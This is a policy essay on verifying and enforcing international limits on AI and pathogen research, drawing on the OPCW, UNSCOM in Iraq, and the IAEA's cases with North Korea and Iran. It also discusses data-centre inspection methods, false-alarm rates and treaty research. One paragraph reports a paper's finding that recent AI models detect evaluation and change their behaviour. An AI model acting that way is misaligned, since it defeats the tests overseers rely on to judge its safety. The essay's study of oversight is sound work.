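The OPCW inspects civilian industry, which makes it a closer model for research than the other two agencies. It carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and about 5,000 plants are open to its inspectors. That averages one visit per plant about every 20 years, though inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals. At most of the other plants, they give the government five days' notice and get 24 hours on site.

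Inspectors can test a sample for particular substances without learning what else is in it. An ordinary chemical analyser would identify many of the compounds in a sample, including a company's secret ingredients. The OPCW can instead run its machines in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample only with a library of substances relevant to the treaty. The inspector learns only whether any of them is present. A DNA sequencer could do the same with a list of known pathogens, though it would be of little help with a new one.

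Managed access applies the same idea to buildings. A host might let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. This protects secrets reasonably well, but a country's rivals have never tested it in a real challenge inspection. Governments have good reasons not to ask for one. They would have to show some of their evidence, which might expose a spy, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused country would claim to have been cleared. It might also demand an inspection in return. Most governments prefer to raise their suspicions in private. If a research authority relied on members to accuse one another, they would probably be just as reluctant, so its staff would need the right to choose sites themselves.

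### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687. Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The order covered research facilities as well as factories and stockpiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that Iraq obeyed, and gave the nuclear part of that job to the IAEA.

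Iraq formally accepted within days, but under pressure. Refusal could have restarted the war, and the Council had banned Iraqi oil exports until the country disarmed. In August another resolution gave inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle they wanted to see, and let them fly over the country.

The inspectors soon found things that satellites and earlier visits had missed. In June 1991 one team photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found papers on the design of a bomb, and Iraqi officials held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get the papers back. Over the next few years inspectors supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents.

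Long-term monitoring began only in 1994, because Iraq had refused for two years to accept the plan for it. The monitoring showed inspectors more of a country's science than any international staff has seen before or since. Resident teams worked from a centre in Baghdad, which received pictures from cameras at factories and missile test sites. Instruments sampled the air near chemical plants, and inspectors put numbered tags on equipment that could have military uses. Iraq had to report regularly on hundreds of sites, and from 1996 foreign suppliers had to report certain goods they sold to Iraq. The biological team went to universities, vaccine plants, breweries and dairies, because all of them could grow microbes.

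Even these inspectors initially missed Iraq's germ weapons programme. Iraq claimed that it had done only a little research on defence against germ weapons. Inspectors visited its main germ factory, al-Hakam, in 1991, and Iraqi officials told them that it made animal feed. The evidence that exposed the programme came mostly from documents. UNSCOM asked foreign companies for their sales records and learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed about 200 kilograms a year. On 1 July 1995, four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August.

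Continuous monitoring still had some value, probably more in discouraging new work than in uncovering old work. Iraq had made the anthrax at Al-Hakam before the inspectors arrived, so they failed to uncover past production rather than current production. Nobody has shown that Iraq made biological weapons at a site while inspectors were monitoring it.

The inspectors also had great trouble proving that weapons no longer existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could never account for them all. UNSCOM reported the gaps, and many governments took them as a sign of hidden stocks. Its successor, UNMOVIC, inspected 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no evidence of an active programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search found no hidden stocks. A research authority would often face the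 same difficulty, because a missing vial might mean a secret project or a student's mistake.

Iraq was liable for the cost of the inspections. At first the money came mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and from other governments. From December 1996 the inspectors received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from oil that the UN allowed Iraq to sell. No parliament could stop this income, but it depended on the Security Council controlling Iraq's exports.

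The worst damage came from spying. UNSCOM borrowed most of its staff from governments, which often kept paying them, and it relied on foreign intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. By 1996 it was also intercepting the radio messages of the Iraqi units that hid weapons and documents from it. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from the monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi army.

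The inspectors had already left Iraq by then. They withdrew in December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating and hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. UNMOVIC tried to avoid its predecessor's mistakes by employing inspectors directly as UN staff. It accepted tips from intelligence agencies but gave them no information in return.

The Iraqi case shows that monitoring on this scale is technically possible in a medium-sized country. It is a poor guide to what the United States or China would accept, because Iraq agreed to monitoring under ceasefire terms set by the Security Council after losing a war, and neither country is likely to be in that position. Global monitoring would also take more work. UNSCOM watched hundreds of sites, while the United States alone has well over a thousand BSL-3 laboratories.

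### Why research is harder to check than uranium

Nuclear inspectors can track material by weight because uranium does not multiply, and a bomb needs kilograms of it or of plutonium. If 100 kilograms enter a plant and 90 come out, someone has to account for the other 10. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make one bomb, so its inspectors know roughly how large a loss they must be able to detect.

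Microbes multiply, so inspectors cannot track them by checking that quantities balance. Inspectors can still examine notebooks, DNA orders, animal records and genetic sequences. These may show what a team did, but the risk often comes from what the team was about to learn. The Australian researchers who made a deadly mousepox virus did not expect it to kill vaccinated mice, and an inspector reading their plans probably would not have either.

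Inspectors can count AI chips, and random checks are effective if they can tell what each chip is doing. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for banned work. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. But inspectors can't sample ideas this way, and a researcher may test a better training method on very few chips.

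A finished model is also difficult to judge. Inspectors could test whether it helps people make weapons, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A uranium sample does not change in response to inspection. The paper adds that full access to a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve the problem.

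### What inspectors could check in a data centre

Two studies set out how governments could verify limits on large AI projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a rich and capable government. They conclude that countries could probably check many agreements even if they had to start very soon, provided they had the political will to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues (July 2025) draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six approaches, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself.

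| Approach | How it would work | Condition in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of its work | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the power used with the declared work and repeat part of it | Needs development |
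| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | In use already |

The approaches that need no new technology are also the least predictable. How much a whistleblower programme reveals depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In Iraq, Hussein Kamel's defection revealed more about germ weapons than years of visits had, but in 2003 many scientists would not speak to UNMOVIC without an official or a tape recorder present. American engineers might feel freer to talk than Iraqi scientists did, so a whistleblower programme could reveal more about the more open country, and that country's government would notice the imbalance.

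Physical inspections can partly make up for missing technology. Chips that could prove their own location would let inspectors check them remotely, but existing chips are not secure enough for this. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could instead visit data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes them. The IAEA does something similar with fuel rods.

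Access could also help inspectors separate training from ordinary use. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data. A group of chips answering users' questions needs to exchange far less data with chips outside the group. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The company could still serve its customers, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but would not need to read the company's code.

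This method is becoming weaker because developers increasingly improve a model by having it produce many answers and learn from the best ones. Much of that computing looks like ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about the first, largest stage of training and acknowledged that later agreements might have to cover other stages and the use of models.

Other methods are further off. Belfield favours cryptographic checks. In one of them, an auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with something undeclared. To confirm what the chips had been doing, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on computers that both countries trusted. No such shared computers exist, and two rivals would find it hard to agree on who should build them. A secure device attached to each chip could be ready sooner. It would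 record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

They also advise inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards, because a search for hidden data centres may well fail. Better methods of training across several sites make tracking chips more important, since several smaller data centres could then do the work of one large one.

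Both studies are plans, and nobody has tested most of the equipment against a determined opponent. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect a skilled government to be able to evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. They also point out that even perfect checks on compliance do not show that a rule prevents the danger. An inspector might prove that a company stayed below 10²⁴ operations when the danger began at 10²³.

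Some of the equipment could be abused. A device that can inspect a chip might also be used to steal information from it or switch it off, and Iraq's relay stations show why a host would worry. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine every device before it is installed, and that several parties must approve any action that shuts chips down.

### When most alarms are false

An authority with continuous access would collect far more film and data than its staff could watch, so software would have to pick out what looked suspicious. Violations would presumably be rare, so even very accurate software could flag many more lawful projects than unlawful ones. Suppose that one project in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that the software flags 99 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful projects. Out of a million projects, it would flag 99 that broke the rules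 and 9,999 that did not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful projects | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99 would be true, or about one in a hundred. Inspectors would spend nearly all their time investigating innocent scientists. After a few months, they might stop taking alarms seriously.

Checking each alarm with a second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if the two tests' errors were independent. About 98 violations and 100 lawful projects would still be flagged, so about half of the remaining alarms would be true. A third such test would raise that share to about 99 per cent. But independent tests would be difficult to find. An unusual but harmless experiment that caused a false alarm in the software analysing notebooks might well cause one in the software analysing camera footage.

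Continuous access can make the problem of false alarms worse. Software that had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a laboratory each day would flag 97 per cent of innocent laboratories at least once a year. If Bostrom's universal surveillance wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of people a year, it would flag 83 million innocent people.

Monitoring only a short list of dangerous projects would avoid most of this trouble. If the authority watched 1,000 projects and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, inspectors could check each of the ten false alarms by telephone or with a visit. This is a practical argument for the narrow agency, or for the top tier of the Maryland design, that doesn't depend on anyone's view of privacy.

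### Who the inspectors would be

The IAEA says its safeguards department had about 870 people from nearly 100 countries in 2022, including about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field. A research authority might need a similar number but would have more trouble recruiting them. Inspectors have to understand the work well enough to notice what is wrong, which already worried the planners of atomic control in 1946. A leading AI company can pay an engineer many times what the UN pays. In biology the pay is closer, but few people have worked in a BSL-4 laboratory, and most of those who have would be inspecting former colleagues.

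Short periods of service would keep inspectors' knowledge up to date. For this reason, and to give people from more countries a turn, the IAEA and the OPCW normally limit most professional staff to about seven years. But these limits also mean that experienced people keep leaving, and an inspector who expects to look for a job in industry soon may not want to offend the company being inspected.

Governments worry more about inspectors' loyalty. IAEA inspectors promise to take no instructions from any government, but nobody can be sure that an inspector does not also report to an intelligence agency at home. Host countries can refuse particular inspectors, and some have used this right to keep out the most experienced. At an AI authority, the temptation to spy would be enormous, because a look at the right file might be worth billions of dollars. The authority could reduce the danger by sending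 inspectors in mixed teams, giving each person only part of the information and keeping company data on computers at the site.

Outsiders would also try to spy on the authority. In 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car park beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. American intelligence tapped the telephone of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, because the Bush administration thought him too lenient towards Iran, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* reports. An authority that held the plans of every dangerous experiment would be a far more attractive target than either agency. For this reason, the Maryland group's decision to leave most records on local servers looks wise, even though it makes concealment easier.

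Governments can also apply pressure openly. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, accusing him of bad management. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, but by then his successors knew that they could be removed too.

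Rivals could avoid some of these difficulties by inspecting each other. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have run a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country knows whom its visitors work for and has the same rights in return. Under the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They stayed for 13 years, and the Americans kept monitoring the same factory until December 2009 under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The inspectors watched the gates but had no general right to move around inside.

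For AI, this kind of exchange between the United States and China seems more realistic than a large international staff. Each country would trust its own people's findings, and neither would see more than the other. The arrangement suits biology less well because dozens of countries have relevant laboratories and most could not send experts to all the others. An international inspectorate would be more useful for biology, especially if it began with accidents, where inspectors would learn fewer secrets that they could leak.

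### Trials that would show what inspectors can learn

Before negotiating a treaty, governments could test how much continuous access helps inspectors. Organisers could prepare records, samples and film from several hundred harmless biology projects, and secretly plant rule breaches in some of them. One team of inspectors would see only declarations and publications. Another would also visit the laboratories, and a third would have the notebooks, cameras and data feeds all year. The organisers would then compare how many breaches each team found and how often it wrongly accused a laboratory. If occasional visits worked almost as well as cameras, negotiators could drop the demand for continuous access, which governments dislike most.

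The trial would have to be fairly large, because a team that detects only 90 per cent of breaches would still have about a 4 per cent chance of finding all of 30 planted ones. To support a claim of 99 per cent detection, a team would have to find all of about 300 planted breaches. Anyone who promises that accuracy for a research authority should be asked for results from a trial of that size.

In AI, the data-centre trial that would test Coe and Vaynman's theory could also show what each kind of access adds, if inspectors received power readings first, then network data, then physical access. The trial should include newer kinds of training that resemble ordinary use, because the simpler ways of telling training from use may fail there. In a separate test, inspectors could try to find a small team working on a forbidden training method among many teams doing permitted research. If they could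 find the team only by reading everybody's code, a treaty might still limit large training runs, but a ban on the research behind them would depend mainly on whistleblowers and spies.

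## Who would enforce the rules

If inspectors find a laboratory doing a forbidden experiment without its government's knowledge, the government can close the laboratory and prosecute those responsible. The international authority then only needs to check that it did. Enforcement is harder when the government ordered the work or refuses to stop it. Inspectors cannot arrest ministers, so other governments have to decide what to do, and each has its own trade and alliances to consider.

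### From a finding to a penalty

Designers of new agencies most often copy the IAEA's procedure. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the IAEA's board.

| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the breach | Inspectors | The state keeps them out, or the evidence is unclear |
| Finding non-compliance | The board, made up of 35 states | Members prefer to keep negotiating |
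| Reporting it to the Security Council | The board, sometimes in a separate vote | Members postpone the vote |
| Ordering sanctions or force | The Security Council | Fewer than nine votes in favour, or one veto |
| Carrying out the order | All states, monitored by a committee and experts | States trade in secret or obstruct the committee |

The agency can do a little by itself. It can withdraw technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a state's membership rights. Under its statute the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the board has considerable freedom to decide which breaches count and how long to wait before reporting them.

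Good detection may not deter violations if punishment rarely follows. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from a violation and lose them only if punished, and that inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. If punishment always followed detection, an additional penalty of 2.5 points would cancel the expected gain. If vetoes and delays meant that only a quarter of detected violations were punished, the chance of punishment would fall to 20 per cent and the additional penalty would have to be 40 points. Even with perfect detection, it would have to be 30 points.

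### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks. The Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

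A bargain worked better. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years but broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed it had to give only one more day's notice, because the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993.

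The board reported the matter to the Council again that February. The Council imposed its first sanctions more than three and a half years later, on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. China and Russia voted for those sanctions and for much harsher ones up to 2017, which banned most North Korean exports. The sanctions hurt the economy but did not make North Korea give up its weapons. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended 14 years of monitoring by UN experts.

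*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the right to leave the treaty as a central weakness of nuclear safeguards. But a treaty without that right would probably not have kept inspectors in North Korea, which had expelled them before announcing its withdrawal. Other governments had no acceptable way to force it to comply. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, a city of about 10 million people.

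### Iran and the return of the veto

Iran has gone through the procedure twice. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council voted unanimously for sanctions that December and strengthened them three times by 2010. Iran continued to enrich uranium, but the pressure, especially from American and European restrictions on its oil and banks, helped to produce the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on enrichment, and other governments lifted many of the sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the deal, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Sanctions give a government a reason to comply only if it believes that compliance will end them, and the American withdrawal gave Iran good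 reason to doubt that it would.

The second case concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, with 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to the German broadcaster DW. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. The board postponed its report to the Security Council three times before voting for it on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to block any action.

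The 2015 deal included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision and so restore the sanctions, but none could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September.

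Russia and China said that this was illegal and obstructed the sanctions by other means. A year later the committee in charge of the sanctions had still not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every state, but the UN had no experts checking whether states obeyed them.

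A research authority could copy snapback, for instance by having chip exports to a country stop automatically if inspectors lost access. The great powers would have to agree to the rule before they knew whom it would hurt. Iran's case shows that they would also have to keep cooperating afterwards, because people still have to carry out an automatic penalty.

Pressure on Iran also reduced what inspectors could see. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran voluntarily accepted the Additional Protocol's wider inspections from December 2003 until February 2006, the month of the first report to the Council. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) recounts that Iran suspended cooperation after the bombing in 2025, and that another critical resolution that November led it to cancel an arrangement for resuming inspections. A second war began in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran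 signed a memorandum on ending it, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors were expected to return, but the fighting then resumed.

By mid-November, the agency's inspectors had visited only one facility, the Bushehr power station, in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

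The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, something no inspector could have done. But before the strikes the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. Force may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years while making it much harder to know whether Iran is building one.

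### Syria disarms under threat

The best example of a successful threat is Syria in 2013. After the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August, the United States prepared to bomb Syrian forces. Russia, Syria's ally, suggested that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan in mid-September, and the Security Council adopted it unanimously on 27 September. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, ten months after the attack.

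The threat worked because it was believable and the demand was limited. President Bashar al-Assad could give up the declared stockpile and remain in power, and Russia could support the plan without abandoning him. These conditions did not last. Under the Council's resolution, any punishment for cheating required a further vote, which Russia could veto.

Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine in 2014. Countries may lawfully possess chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, but may not use it as a weapon. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over these attacks. That April a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. Joint investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons agency blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.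 In April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in the town of Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian facilities.

Members of the chemical weapons agency did what they could without the Council. In June 2018 they voted to let its staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote in the agency. Neither step gave inspectors access to the hidden weapons. Inspectors got their best chance to search after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in.

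Even so, the disarmament of 2013 and 2014 was worthwhile. It took away most of a stockpile that Assad's forces could have used on a far larger scale and that rebels might have captured. But if an authority achieved as much with a secret pathogen programme, it would remove only part of the danger, because the destroyed stock could be regrown from a single hidden vial.

### Whether broad membership would help

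Steinbruner and colleagues argued that a defiant state would find it much harder to resist an oversight system that all the major countries had adopted. If nearly every country complied, the Security Council might be more willing to impose inspections on suspect sites. An unresolved dispute within the authority could trigger these inspections. Sanctions, and in extreme cases military force, would also be more credible once most countries were following clear rules. They thought this view was at least as plausible as the opposite claim that rogue states are inevitable.

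Iran's two referrals are a fairly good test of how much wide membership matters to enforcement. The same board reported Iran both times under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet Russia and China voted for sanctions the first time and protected Iran the second time. Membership cannot explain the difference, because the treaty had nearly 190 parties in 2006 and has 190 now. Relations among the great powers had changed, and Britain accuses Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in its war against Ukraine.

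The Maryland group's claim depends largely on its condition that all the major countries support the system. With that support, broad membership helps because it leaves an accused state with fewer sympathisers and fewer places to buy what it needs. This may be enough against a small country without a powerful ally. But wide membership among other countries cannot overcome a veto when the major countries are divided.

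Governments can still act outside the Council. After the North Korea panel closed, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team, and Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions the same possibility for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence and help its members coordinate their own sanctions, but it can't stop a country outside the group from trading with the violator.

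### What researchers have found about treaties

These cases are dramatic, but most treaties never come before the Security Council. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of treaties more broadly in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of what treaties had achieved, then used a meta-analysis to combine the estimates from the 82 better-quality studies into an overall result.

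Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects. Trade and finance treaties were the only consistent exception. Of the design features negotiators could change, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. The paper therefore recommends that policymakers consider them.

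This is useful evidence against a research treaty with no penalties, but it doesn't show that adding penalties would make one work. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to comply with, as they often do in trade, where each country gains from the others' open markets. Those treaties would then do well partly for reasons unrelated to the penalties. Comparing members with non-members can also miss a treaty's effect if non-members change their behaviour too. Hoffman and colleagues found that the treaties that worked did so more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes, which is encouraging for people who would rely on scientists' professional habits.

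*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that high compliance is a poor measure of a treaty's success. Other scholars had noticed that states usually obey treaties despite weak enforcement. The paper replies that states may obey because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. It defines a treaty's "depth" as how much the treaty changes what states would otherwise do. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment.

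Suppose one treaty requires ten countries to close one laboratory each, and all ten were going to do so anyway. Compliance is 100 per cent, but the treaty has achieved nothing. A second treaty requires each of the ten to close five laboratories that it wanted to keep, and only six obey. Compliance is 60 per cent, but 30 laboratories have closed because of it.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes played down the role of punishment in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). In their view, governments mostly break treaties because the wording is unclear, they lack money and trained officials, or changes take time. They argued that sanctions are expensive and seldom used, and that reporting, technical help and persistent questioning do more good and humiliate violators less.

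Both sides are probably right about different violations. A poor country whose laboratories have faulty air filters and no trained safety officers needs help, and fining it would leave less money for filters. A government that secretly trains a forbidden AI system in order to overtake a rival already understands the rules. A treaty halting frontier AI would be extremely deep, since the leading countries would give up something they badly want, so the Downs argument applies fully to it.

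Well-designed rules can sometimes reduce the need for punishment by making violations difficult. Ronald Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), compared two rules against oil pollution from tankers. One limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could see them, and captains often broke it. The other required owners to fit equipment that reduced the need to discharge oil. Owners overwhelmingly obeyed, because shipbuilders, insurers and inspectors would not deal with a tanker that lacked the equipment. Rules for chip makers and DNA suppliers could work the same way.

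### Great powers and small states

| Means | Against a small state | Against a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefits, such as research money or access to AI | Strong if no other country offers them | Weak, because it can often provide its own |
| Trade measures | Severe for a country that depends on a few markets | Expensive for both sides, with a high risk of retaliation |
| Export controls | Can stop a large AI project, but do less in biology | Can slow it, while encouraging it to make its own equipment |
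| UN sanctions | Possible unless a permanent member objects | Unavailable against a permanent member |
| Force | Possible, but may drive the work into hiding | Risks nuclear war |

Sanctions work best for limited demands. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged them at least partly successful in about a third of 204 episodes, and in about half of those that sought only a modest change in policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition of that study had counted as successes and accepted only five. Both counts may understate the value of sanctions because they can miss governments that gave in to a quiet threat. On either count, sanctions are a weak way to make a state abandon a programme it considers vital.

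Force has had mixed results even against weaker states. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear weapons work, which continued until the Gulf War. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and as far as anyone knows Syria never rebuilt it. Pathogen laboratories and data centres are worse targets than reactors. Bombing a laboratory could release pathogens, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of an AI model stored elsewhere.

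A great power has more ways to resist punishment. Russia vetoed the Security Council's response to its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves and restricted its technology imports, but Russia was still fighting three years later. China can retaliate economically. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic and military products. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended those controls, and the United States suspended a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

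Great powers can still punish one another by withdrawing cooperation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States had no court to turn to, but it refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The same method later failed with Russia. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty five years later.

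The main penalty for breaking an agreement between equals is therefore that the agreement ends. This could deter a government that valued the other side's restraint more than a few months' lead, but not one that expected those months to decide the race.

### Enforcement in time

Even the fastest of these responses may be too slow to stop dangerous research. In Syria, with a massacre on television and American warships in position, the Council took 37 days to adopt a plan. The first sanctions on Iran came more than four years after Natanz was exposed. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years to resolve, but the delay did little harm because the Soviet Union had not finished building the radar.

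A large data centre needs much less time. One with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take about seven hours to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would reach 10²⁶, the threshold on which Belfield based his plan, in 29 days. Biology can be quick too. In 2003 American scientists took two weeks to assemble a bacteria-infecting virus from synthetic DNA.

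Only people with direct control of the work can stop it in that time. A company can end a training run, a government can send police or cut off the electricity, and a laboratory director can lock a door. Foreign governments can act quickly only if they already control something the project needs, such as a licence key for the chips, or if they use sabotage or force.

This is a strong argument for requiring permission in advance. Under the Maryland design, reviewers would have 45 or 60 days to decide, and the scientist could not start until they did. The authority would have to stop an experiment already under way only if someone had started it without asking.

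Penalties imposed after a violation may still deter the next violator, and they can stop a careless laboratory from repeating its mistake. They cannot undo the release of a pathogen or the theft of a dangerous model, and a government that had gained a decisive advantage from a forbidden AI system might no longer fear sanctions. The more sudden and permanent the harm, the more an authority would have to rely on prevention.

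### What would show whether this is enough

Governments could stage violations to test how quickly officials would respond. Inspectors would report a staged violation at a volunteer data centre without warning the officials who had to respond, and observers would record how long it took to stop the computers. A similar exercise could use a laboratory with harmless microbes. If host governments regularly acted within hours, the lack of a world police force would matter little for violations they wanted to stop.

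A rehearsal would not show how a government would treat its own secret project. Negotiators could learn something about that by proposing automatic penalties. If inspectors lost access, for example, the other members would stop supplying chips and equipment, and would resume only after a vote in which the accused state had no veto. The United States and China would have to accept this rule too. If either refused to be bound by it while supporting it for everyone else, other governments would know that the treaty had no real penalty for the countries where one mattered most.

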